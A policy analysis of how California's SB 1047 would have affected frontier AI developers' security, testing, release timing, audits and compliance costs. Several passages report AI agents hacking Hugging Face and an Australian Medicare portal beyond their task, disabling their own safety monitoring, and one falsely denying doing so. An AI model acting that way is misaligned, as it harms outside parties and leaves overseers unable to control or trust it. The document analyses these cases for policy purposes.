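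Competition discourages companies from adopting stronger security alone. Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL4 for models that could largely automate AI research, but only if the whole frontier field adopts it, and Williams and Freund report that Anthropic now takes a similar view of some of its own commitments. SB 1047 could have helped because it would have applied to every large developer doing business in California. But if courts had judged what was reasonable by what other companies did, while each company waited for the others, the legal standard might have stayed near SL3.

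The bill required security before training began and did not mention phasing it in, even though a thief who copied a model on the first day of training would gain very little because it would have no valuable abilities yet. A developer could have started with lighter protection, arguing that the risk was still low, and strengthened it as the model improved. It is uncertain whether a court would have accepted that argument.

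### Could a court have stopped a run?

The Attorney General could have sought an injunction over any violation, even a harmless one, so a developer that began training without a protocol could have faced an order to stop.

Anthropic called this power "a vector for overreach". In its July letter, Anthropic argued that AI safety had few settled practices, that officials had no experience of building frontier models, and that the state might be wrong about what reduces catastrophic risk. An Attorney General could have sued because the state's experts considered a developer's security inadequate, even if most specialists disagreed. In August, Anthropic also urged the state not to use the bill for unrelated goals.

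To halt a run, the Attorney General would have needed a judge's order and evidence of a violation. When deciding whether to issue a temporary order before trial, California judges generally consider how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more while the case continues. The California Supreme Court gave governments an advantage in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). If a law specifically provides for injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the public would suffer more. If the defendant then shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, the judge must compare the actual harms to both sides.

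Under that rule, the state might not have needed to show that the model was about to hurt anyone. The strength of its case would have depended on which duty it accused the developer of breaching. A missing protocol would have been easy to prove, because the developer had to publish one, but the developer could have fixed the problem fairly quickly if it already had a draft. A dispute over security would have required expert witnesses, and the developer could have argued that its protections matched its competitors'.

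To delay a training run, the state would first have had to learn of a problem. It would have had the developer's safety and security protocol, but the bill did not require developers to announce a training run or prove that their security worked. An early case would probably have started with a whistleblower. Starting in 2026, auditors could also have reported problems, though perhaps only after the run had finished.

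Halting a training run would have been expensive, but it would not necessarily have destroyed any work, because the developer could resume from its last saved copy of the model. Suppose a run uses $100 million of computing over 100 days, or $1 million a day. A two-week halt would leave $14 million of computing idle unless the company could use the chips for something else.

### Two illustrative timelines

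The figures below are assumptions, chosen to show how the bill's duties would have interacted with the rest of a project. Both developers start every task at once, assign separate staff to each, and need 26 weeks to prepare their chips and data. The newcomer is a well-funded company with no safety framework and a small security team.

| Task | Developer with a framework | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
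| Chips and data | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Protocol | 6 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Shutdown capability | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Security | 12 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Training can start | Week 26 | Week 40 |
| Delay from the bill | None | 14 weeks |

The established developer finishes its legal work 14 weeks before the chips are ready. The newcomer also writes its protocol in time, though this takes almost five months, and only its security work delays the training run. If the same small team had to build the shutdown system before starting on security, the delay would grow to 22 weeks. If the newcomer were also building a data center that took a year, there would be no delay.

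A newcomer could have had more trouble in the bill's first months. Newsom had until September 30, 2024 to sign it, and the duties would have begun about 13 weeks later, on January 1, 2025. On the same assumptions, a newcomer that started work only once he signed, and planned to begin training in early January, would have finished its protocol about seven weeks late and its security about 27 weeks late. It could have reduced the delay by starting work when the legislature passed the bill in August. It might have avoided the delay by beginning the run in December, although the bill was unclear about how it treated runs that began before January 1.

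The established developer's result depends on its security already being close to what the law required. If "reasonable" had meant SL4 and the upgrade had taken 78 weeks, its run would have started a year late. The bill did not rule out that reading, but it was unlikely in 2025, when no developer had reached SL4.

The newcomer might not have waited the full 14 weeks. Since nobody had to approve its security, its own lawyers and executives would have decided when the protections were reasonable. They could have started training in week 26 with the work unfinished. That would have risked an injunction, but the large fines would have applied only if the violation caused harm or imminent danger.

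## Could the final bill have delayed internal use or a public release?

After training a covered model, a developer would have had to assess the model's capacity for critical harm, record its tests, add safeguards and make the model's actions traceable before putting it to use, even if only its own staff would use it. For a developer that already tested its models, these steps were the most likely source of delay, because internal use can begin weeks before a public launch.

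### The four steps

A developer would have had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. If it concluded that the model was, it could still have used the model, but it would have had to protect against that harm. To save time, a developer could have assumed the model was capable and gone straight to the safeguards, though it would still have needed some testing to choose ones that worked.

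The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the tests. It only had to do this "as and when reasonably possible", so it could probably have finished some of the write-up after use began.

The right safeguards would have depended on who would use the model. Internal use might have needed only restricted access and monitoring, while a public release would also have needed protection against deliberate misuse. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored. At that rate, monitoring $10 million worth of model use would cost another $2 million, but it would delay the model only if the company were short of chips.

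For a model on the developer's own servers, logs of who used it and what it did would have provided most of the traceability. The bill required only reasonable care here. Mowshowitz contrasted this with AB 3211, another California bill, which called for watermarks that were 99 percent reliable. He also pointed out that reasonable care takes costs into account, so a developer would not have had to make an unreasonable effort. This standard applied to the safeguards and traceability, but the bill required the assessment without that qualifier.

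### Why internal use counted

The California Legislature exempted only use that was "exclusively related" to training the model, evaluating it or complying with the law, which made the exemption narrow:

- Researchers who used the model to help build the next one would have needed the four steps first, because the exemption covered only the training of the model itself.
- Security staff who tested whether the model could design a weapon would not.
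- An early trial with customers is harder to classify. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. The feedback helps to evaluate the model, but partners who were also getting their own work done would probably have taken the trial outside the exemption.

A developer that scheduled its dangerous-capability tests to finish just before the public launch could therefore have broken the law weeks earlier, when its staff started using the model.

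The exemption for evaluation also left a gap. In 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 1047 would not have required the four steps before that test if the test counted as "reasonable evaluation", though the developer's cybersecurity duties would already have applied.

### The ban on unreasonable risk

The bill would also have banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped a developer even after it completed the four steps. The assessment covered what the model could do, but the ban depended on the danger that remained given the model's safeguards and users, so the same model could have been legal to use inside a company and illegal to offer to the public.

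The developer would have made this judgment first, without anyone's approval, and the Attorney General could have challenged it in court afterwards.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which is nearly circular. American lawyers often explain the idea with a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution for which:

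Cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose four more weeks of testing would cost a developer $100 million in lost sales. If the harm at stake were $500 million, the lowest dollar figure in the bill's definition, the tests would have to cut its probability by more than 20 percentage points to justify the wait. For a $50 billion disaster, a cut of more than 0.2 percentage points would be enough. Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely for a new model, and a court probably wouldn't decide a case by arithmetic, but the formula helps explain why the law might require four more weeks for one model and not another.

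#### What would count as evidence

The bill did not prescribe particular tests. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) describe it as requiring a reasonable safety case, a reasoned argument that the model is safe enough. They recommend testing a model both without its safeguards to learn what an attacker who defeated them could do, and with the safeguards to learn how well they work. The table below applies their four combinations of results to the bill's ban.

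| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Little evidence of unreasonable risk | Release probably still reasonable, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| Dangerous abilities found | Restricted access may be reasonable | Strong evidence against release |

Even with a good result, a model might have been more dangerous than the tests suggested because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, testers can't always draw out everything a model can do.

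A developer could also have argued that its model added little to the danger. According to the section-by-section summary, judges would often consider whether an attacker could have caused the harm anyway. The bill's exclusion for publicly available information did not apply to information from another covered model, so a developer whose rival had already released an equally dangerous model would have had to argue that its own release made no difference to the harm.

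### How long developers have tested their models

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. OpenAI said it spent about eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch. City AM reported in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* that testing GPT-4 took six months. Neither number shows how long safety testing delayed the release, because OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait.

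Two years later, OpenAI was apparently allowing much less time. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarized an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had cut testing from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, and the short deadlines applied to outside groups as well as staff. City AM wrote that testers sometimes had less than a week, and quoted one who called this reckless.

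By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both introduced checks before internal use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a 24-hour review before the company made the model widely available to staff. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new version as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that a model had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access, but does not give the length of either.

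| Model | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Safety work before the March 2023 release | Six or eight months, depending on the account |
| OpenAI models around April 2025 | Time given to testers | Days, sometimes less than a week |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Review before wide internal use, February 2026 | 24 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From internal use to limited release, February 24 to April 7, 2026 | Six weeks |
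| GPT-6 Astra | From the first warning about its hacking ability to release, August 7 to September 3, 2026 | Almost four weeks |

These periods measure different things, so they do not show a steady trend. Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort now that developers automate much of their testing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours to search for ways around the model's safeguards. That would take about a month on 1,000 chips or three days on 10,000.

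Tests with people are harder to speed up. Anthropic had biologists try to plan a catastrophe with Mythos Preview's help, and had experts probe the model for dangerous knowledge. Because this work takes longer, Anthropic did it on an earlier version of the model and used automated tests to check that the two versions had similar abilities. A developer under SB 1047 could have used the same method to run slow tests during training, leaving less to do at the end.

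### Would "reasonable care" have set a minimum testing time?

The bill did not specify how many days developers had to spend on testing. A court could have considered how rigorously a developer had investigated the risk and how its protocol compared with those of its peers. If most developers tested for two months and one tested for four days, that developer would have needed a good explanation for the shorter test, such as heavy automation.

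If every company had tested for four days, the comparison would have given the state little help. However, the bill made these factors "relevant but not conclusive", which fits an old principle of negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not providing working radios, even though most of the industry did not do so. A court could similarly have found that the whole AI industry was testing too little.

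Judges would have had trouble finding an industry standard. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI slowed its development in August 2026 because of Astra's hacking ability, while Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Either company could have cited its own research in court. The two were also dealing with different models, so a pause at one would not have proved that the other was careless.

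A developer's own protocol could have set a firmer minimum delay, since the bill required the developer to implement it as written. A developer that promised a six-week trial with biologists before any internal use would have had to complete the trial or amend the protocol first. Developers would therefore have had a reason to promise particular results rather than particular durations.

### A routine upgrade

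Most new models improve on one that the company has already tested. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model did not advance the company's frontier of capabilities. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, it judged that model no more capable overall than its existing Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, was more capable, but according to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

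Under SB 1047, the required work would have depended on how the company made the upgrade. A company that trained a new model above the thresholds would have had to complete all four steps, while light fine-tuning of an existing model would have produced a derivative. The assessment clause referred to the original covered model, so the developer apparently could have relied on its earlier assessment, but it would still have needed appropriate safeguards for the derivative. The same would have applied to a version that uses more computing on each answer, such as o3-pro, which OpenAI released in 2025 without its own system card. If the underlying model had been covered, OpenAI would have needed to check that the existing safeguards were still adequate.

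For either kind of upgrade, a developer that already tested its models would probably have lost a few days at most. It could have compared the new model with the old one, kept the same protections if the results were similar, and sent any statement to the Attorney General after the release.

Small delays could still add up. Anthropic published at least five system cards for new models between April 7 and September 1, 2026. If the bill had added three working days to the tests for each of five models, and the same team had tested them all, that team would have spent an extra three weeks testing in under five months. This would have delayed a launch only if the company was waiting for those tests to finish.

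### A model that staff use for weeks before launch

The bill could have caused a longer delay at a company that tested its models while staff were using them. Consider a hypothetical company that finishes training at week 0, needs three weeks for its tests, and wants six weeks of internal use before launch.

| Approach | Internal use starts | Launch |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bill: tests run during internal use | Week 0 | Week 6 |
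| All tests run between training and internal use | Week 3 | Week 9 |
| Two weeks of tests run on an earlier version during training | Week 1 | Week 7 |
| All tests run first, and the company accepts three weeks of internal use | Week 3 | Week 6 |

In the worst case, internal use and launch would both be delayed by three weeks. The company could avoid most of that delay by starting the tests earlier. It could also have staff try the model on realistic tasks solely as an evaluation. Anthropic did something similar when it ran Mythos Preview, under monitoring, on a week of real coding requests from its staff before allowing wider use.

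During a three-week wait for a new model, staff can keep using the old one, so they lose only the extra work the new model would have let them do. If it would make them 10 percent more productive, they lose about a day and a half of work. If it would make them 50 percent more productive, they lose a week and a half. The loss would therefore have grown as AI did more of the research.

The bill was unclear about how often a developer had to repeat these steps. Companies keep changing a model after its main training, and staff may use several versions before launch. On a strict reading, a developer would have had to confirm that each version had appropriate safeguards before using it. A more practical approach would have been to test one version thoroughly, allow a safety margin, and reassess only after a substantial change.

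### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a good test case for the bill because the model was dangerous enough that Anthropic restricted it voluntarily. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

#### Internal use

The 24-hour review focused on whether the model might act against Anthropic's interests from inside its systems. A team from several departments ran about a dozen sets of tests at once, including attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. SB 1047 would also have required Anthropic to assess whether the model could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic had tested the model's abilities during training, so it may already have had much of the evidence. If not, the bill could have delayed the February date by days or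 perhaps weeks.

Waiting longer might not have revealed the worst problems. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it first gave staff access. The review had not tested the model enough on long tasks, and the most worrying behavior appeared only when staff used it for real work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out the same limitation. Reasonable care might therefore have meant giving the model to a small, closely monitored group first, rather than testing it for another month.

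The ban on unreasonable risk would still have applied after February 24. Once Anthropic learned of the incidents, it would have had to decide whether internal use was still lawful. It considered the risk manageable, and a court might have agreed, but the Attorney General could have argued that staff should have stopped using the model until Anthropic fixed the problem.

Anthropic's statement of compliance would have been due by March 26, 30 days after the first internal use. The state would therefore have received a risk assessment before the model was announced, 12 days before Anthropic published the system card. The deadline would not have delayed the April release.

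#### The restricted release

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, 99 percent of which remained unfixed. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz argued that a general release would have given attackers ways into nearly all of the world's software.

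SB 1047 would probably have prohibited a general release in April without strong safeguards, because Anthropic had direct evidence that the model could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The restricted release would have been easier to defend because the partners maintained important software and had agreed to use the model only for cybersecurity.

The bill would therefore have had little effect on Anthropic's April date, but it could have delayed a less cautious company with the same model. The length of that delay is uncertain. In June, about two months after restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar power with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5 was a different model, so two months is only a rough guide to how long the delay might have been.

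### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI also delayed a model on its own initiative. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. The framework called for these precautions. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House.

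OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, because of the Hugging Face break-in. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, it wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks. It released the model on September 3.

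SB 1047 would probably have added little to this delay, because OpenAI was already strengthening its safeguards before release. But if the Preparedness Framework had served as its legal protocol, OpenAI would have had to follow it or amend it, even with a competitor about to launch. The bill might also have prompted an earlier assessment. Whether that would have delayed internal use depends on when staff first used Astra for ordinary work, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

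OpenAI limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities of its Astra model and acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Under SB 1047, a developer could likewise have launched on time with fewer features instead of launching late.

### Deserved delays and cautious lawyers

Mowshowitz argued that a developer that cannot take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards should stop until it has fixed its plan. On this view, the bill would have delayed only releases that ought to wait. Mythos Preview and Astra support his argument, since two leading companies held back these dangerous models without SB 1047 forcing them to.

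Legal review could have caused further delay because lawyers would have had to advise a company before any court had interpreted the law. Mowshowitz wrote that reasonable care ultimately means whatever judges and juries decide it means. Developers also could not have gotten official confirmation that a model was safe enough. The executive who had to sign the statement of compliance within 30 days might have wanted every doubtful result resolved before launch.

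The bill's fines would have been a weak reason to wait. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million. If four more weeks of testing reduced the chance of that fine by one percentage point, the developer would save an expected $1 million, far less than the $100 million in lost sales assumed earlier. A lawyer would have worried more about an injunction, or about damages after a disaster, although a careless developer could already face damages under existing law.

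Companies also take precautions that stop harmless work even when no lawyer has advised them to. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters to block some harmless requests while it worked to make the filters more accurate. If SB 1047 had been in force, people might have blamed it for a decision Anthropic would have made anyway.

Developers would have been most likely to be too cautious about internal use, where the law was least clear. A lawyer unsure whether a staff trial counted as "reasonable evaluation" could have advised the company to wait until all the tests were finished. In the example above, that advice would have delayed the trial by three weeks, even if the trial was legal. At a company that gave its testers only a few days, reasonable care might have required the same three-week delay.

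## What would testing records, audits and reports have cost?

Most of SB 1047's paperwork would have been due after a model was already in use, so it would have cost developers money without delaying their work. The exception was the record of safety tests, which developers would have had to make before using the model, as far as reasonably possible. No developer published a cost for this paperwork, but staff hours, wages and audit fees allow a rough estimate, which can be checked against published figures for similar rules. The estimate here excludes security, the tests themselves, the safeguards and the first draft of the protocol.

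### The paperwork, duty by duty

Test records would have had to be detailed enough for an outsider to replicate the procedure. For an automated test, developers would save the questions, the code, the settings, the scoring method and the exact version of the model, which a well-run team does anyway. A trial in which biologists work with the model for weeks is harder to document, because someone must record how the organizers chose the participants, what help they gave them and how the judges marked the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that in biology even the questions and answer keys may be too dangerous to publish widely. The bill did not require developers to publish these records, but they would have needed somewhere secure to keep them.

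The executive who signed the statement of compliance would have had to describe how they had verified it, including which documents they had read, which tests supported the statement and how to contact any outsiders they had relied on. No executive could check all of that alone, so the heads of testing, security and legal affairs would probably each have confirmed their own part first, as happens with company accounts.

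Staff could have used the bill's whistleblower channel to report a suspected breach of its safety duties "or any other law", so a complaint about unpaid overtime could have qualified for monthly updates and a quarterly report to the directors. In July, Anthropic had warned that the draft's rules for contractors could reach everyone from data labelers to food vendors. Under the final bill, developers had to open the channel to contractors' employees only if they worked on covered models. Federal law already required Google and Meta, as listed companies, to have a confidential channel for accounting complaints, which they could have extended.

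Developers would have had to keep most records for as long as the model was publicly available, plus five years. A company that released a model in January 2025 and withdrew it in January 2028 would have kept the test results until January 2033. Storage is cheap, so most of the cost would have been paying staff to control access and answer requests.

### Official estimates for similar rules

The closest official figure concerns models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. In the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of such models, and owners of very large computing clusters, to report to it every quarter. A company would have had to report any training run planned for the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer questions about its security, its control of the model's weights and its safety test results.

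The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and thought between zero and 15 companies qualified. That is 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each for five. An employee who costs $500,000 for a 2,000-hour year costs $250 an hour, so the rule would have cost each company between $83,000 and $250,000 a year.

SB 1047 would have cost more than the federal figure, because the federal rule would have required companies only to describe what they were doing, not to hire an auditor, run a whistleblower channel or record their tests in enough detail to repeat them. The federal figure is a better guide to the cost of the signed statement and the correspondence with the Attorney General.

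It may also be too low. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the free-market think tank American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) notes that three business groups told the department it had significantly underestimated the work. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, which found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

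California's own estimate for a similar-sounding duty, the risk assessments that new privacy rules require of businesses handling sensitive personal data, is far smaller. According to Rinehart, economists working for the state assumed 120 hours of work in the first year at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 for each business, and 15 to 30 percent of that in later years. But this was an average for thousands of ordinary businesses. Even at $250 an hour, the first year would cost only $30,000, which would not pay for an assessment of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. The drop after the first year is more useful, because the costs of SB 1047's whistleblower channel and filing systems would probably have fallen too, though the audit would have cost about the same every year.

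#### Europe

Estimates for the European Union's AI Act are often quoted as percentages, which can mislead. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17 percent to development costs. A fixed cost of €400,000 is 17 percent of a €2.4 million project but 0.4 percent of a €100 million one. Germany's Federal Statistical Office, quoted in *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, estimated that compliance for a "high-risk" system would cost about $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that. Systems are classed as high-risk based on what they are used for, such as screening job applicants. The Act has separate duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission. That is a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

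The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more useful, because it prices the largest general-purpose models and shows its working. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, used the most demanding draft then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it assumed:

- five extra staff running tests for a little over five months, at about €644,000;
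- outside evaluators at $3,000 a day for 30 days, with fees, support staff and a 90 percent chance of having to do it all twice, at about €410,000;
- technical documentation and a quality management system, at €360,000.

The total is about €1.4 million, which the Future Society described as 0.07 percent of the investment in the model. The percentage is low because the Future Society divided the cost by nearly €2 billion, most of it the full price of chips and other hardware that a company can reuse for its next model. SB 1047 counted only the cost of the computing used. By that measure, the same work, about $1.5 million at the analysis's exchange rate, would be 1.5 percent of a $100 million training run and 0.15 percent of a $1 billion one.

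The European draft also required outside evaluation of each model before release, whereas SB 1047 required one audit of the developer each year. But the Future Society counted only what the draft would add to the cost of testing that companies already did, and its estimate did not include a whistleblower channel or incident reports.

#### Why chatbot estimates are weak evidence

Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours each rule would take. For the Commerce Department's rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. The official estimate was 333. For California's risk assessments, ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250 hours, and Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580. The official estimate was 120. Rinehart took the results to suggest that officials systematically underestimate the burden.

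The chatbots had no timesheets or invoices to use, because no company had yet complied with these rules. Their answers depended partly on how Rinehart described the role, and he did not check the method against a rule whose real cost is known. Agreement between the chatbots would have been weak evidence of accuracy, since they learned from much of the same text. Two of the three gave estimates close to the official figure for the Commerce Department's rule.

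A later set of estimates had similar problems. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill*, used four chatbots to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. Their estimates of the ten-year cost per company ran from $620,000 to $8.3 million, though the low figure was for a company using such a system and the high one for a company building it. Rinehart had to adjust one chatbot's results because they covered two systems instead of one. He also reports chatbot estimates for New York's RAISE Act, which, like SB 1047, regulates frontier developers. These ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and are plausible but still guesses.

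### What an auditor would have checked, and for how much

Much of the auditor's work would have been checking facts, such as whether the company had published its protocol before training began, run the tests it promised in the protocol, kept the records and filed its statement on time. The auditor would also have reviewed internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority to do the job. The lead auditor would have signed the report.

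Other parts of the audit called for judgment, because the bill required "reasonable" cybersecurity and reasonable care over safeguards, which an auditor can't assess with a checklist alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows how developers avoid this difficulty in audits they arrange themselves. Anthropic's outside reviews leave out "substantive outcomes", and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promises yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had to go further and judge what was reasonable.

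The price would have depended on how much further. Brundage and colleagues give loose estimates, which they call very uncertain, for audits of different depth:

| Depth of audit | What the auditors do | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Test one system over a few weeks or months, relying heavily on what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate | Spend months rerunning some of the company's tests, reading its decision records and interviewing staff | $1 million or more |
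| High or very high | Monitor the whole company continuously | Several million dollars a year |

SB 1047's audit looks closest to the moderate level, since it covered all of the developer's duties and gave the auditor access to unredacted material. A cheaper audit might have been enough at first, because the bill did not tell auditors to rerun any tests. An estimate of $300,000 to $2 million a year for the audit seems reasonable. The developer's staff would also have had to find documents and sit for interviews. The Future Society assumed this would take the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees up to three months, or about 750 hours, for each evaluation.

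#### A shortage of independent auditors

Five audits a year would have needed few people. At $3,000 a day, a $1 million audit pays for 333 days of expert work, so five would have kept seven or eight specialists busy full time. Finding independent specialists would have been harder. Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small, and many of these experts own shares in AI companies. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers could hardly have stayed below that limit, because there were only about five. Some auditors might also have turned down the riskiest clients for fear of a lawsuit far larger than their fee.

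SB 1047 would have made audits compulsory in January 2026. That month, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already carry out limited audits, and expected moderate ones to become practical in the first half of the year, given some investment. A developer could probably have scheduled its first audit for late 2026, but it might still have been fairly shallow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), published shortly after the veto, also found that developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to review a structured argument that a model was safe. Auditors would have needed much the same skill to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

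#### Anthropic's worry about state rules

In its August letter, Anthropic worried about how the Government Operations Agency's binding audit rules would interact with its nonbinding safety guidance. The agency would have shaped the conditions for audits, and auditors would have had to measure compliance with every duty in the bill, including the vague ones about reasonable care. An auditor unsure what counted as reasonable might have relied on the guidance, which would have made optional advice a requirement in practice.

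Anthropic did not expect this, but it found the text ambiguous enough to raise the concern. It thought good rules could create clear standards and a working market for audits, while bad ones could distract auditors from the main safety questions.

The yearly audit fee could also have risen from about $1 million to several million if the agency's rules had required continuous monitoring. The bill offered some protection against this by requiring the agency to aim for efficient audits, consider comments from industry and get its rules approved by the Board of Frontier Models.

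### Reporting incidents within 72 hours

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. If staff found signs on a Friday evening that a model had been stolen, the report would have been due on Monday evening. Anthropic wanted 15 days because it expected the shorter deadline to distract the people responding. In the first three days, the engineers who understand the problem best are also trying to contain it, and the company may not yet know the cause. SB 53 later allowed 15 days in most cases.

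The burden would have been lighter than this suggests, because the bill did not specify what a report had to contain. A developer could probably have sent a short notice within three days and supplied the details later. The deadline was not unusually strict either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as summarized in *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The code reserves the shortest deadline for the worst events, which addresses part of Anthropic's objection.

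#### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

OpenAI's record in 2026 gives some idea of how often a developer would have had to report incidents. By October 16, the company had published 19 cases of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Assuming the models involved were large enough for the bill to cover, OpenAI would have had to report a case only if it was one of the listed kinds of event, such as autonomous behavior that no user requested, and it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm.

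In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If no user had asked for the break-in, it was one of the kinds of incident listed in SB 1047.

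The second test is harder to meet. A breach with minor effects falls far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and the bill's definition of critical infrastructure covered only systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect in California. The Attorney General could have argued that an agent that broke into a health portal might break into a hospital or a power grid next. But then the breach would have revealed a danger, and the test was whether the incident had increased one. On a strict reading, OpenAI would probably not have had to report it. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's Attorney General, and the bill did not require anyone to tell Australia.

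On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). These cases fit the definition better, because the list included critical failures of technical controls and weakening a safeguard directly makes harm more likely. OpenAI would probably have had to report them if the monitoring guarded against catastrophic misuse and no backup was running.

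**The Hugging Face break-in.** OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. Someone had asked them to hack, but presumably not to attack an outside company. Many developers download models from Hugging Face, and an intruder with enough access could have used it to spread malicious software. The matter would have depended on whether the agents had that much access. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because of the break-in, which would have made it hard to argue that the risk was trivial.

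A company unsure whether it had to report would probably have done so. If a report takes between 40 hours at $250 an hour and 100 hours at $500 an hour, it costs $10,000 to $50,000, and reporting all 19 cases would have cost $190,000 to $950,000. That is cheap compared with a lawsuit over a missing report, though the Attorney General could have received many notices about minor events.

### A low and a high total

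The table below adds up these parts for one covered model over one year. The hours are illustrative assumptions, since no company has published its own. In the low case, the developer already keeps good records and has few incidents to report. In the high case, the developer starts with very little record-keeping, documents many tests by hand, relies on outside lawyers and reports roughly as many incidents as OpenAI disclosed.

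| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | 500 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Yearly review of protocol and safeguards | 200 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Staff time for the audit | 400 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Signed statement | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Incident reports | 40 hours (one report) | 2,000 hours (20 reports, 100 hours each) |
| Whistleblower channel | 200 hours (10 complaints, 20 hours each) | 2,000 hours (100 complaints, 20 hours each) |
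| Record-keeping | 60 hours | 1,000 hours |
| **Total staff time** | **1,500 hours** | **15,000 hours** |
| Cost per hour | $250 | $500 |
| Staff cost | $375,000 | $7.5 million |
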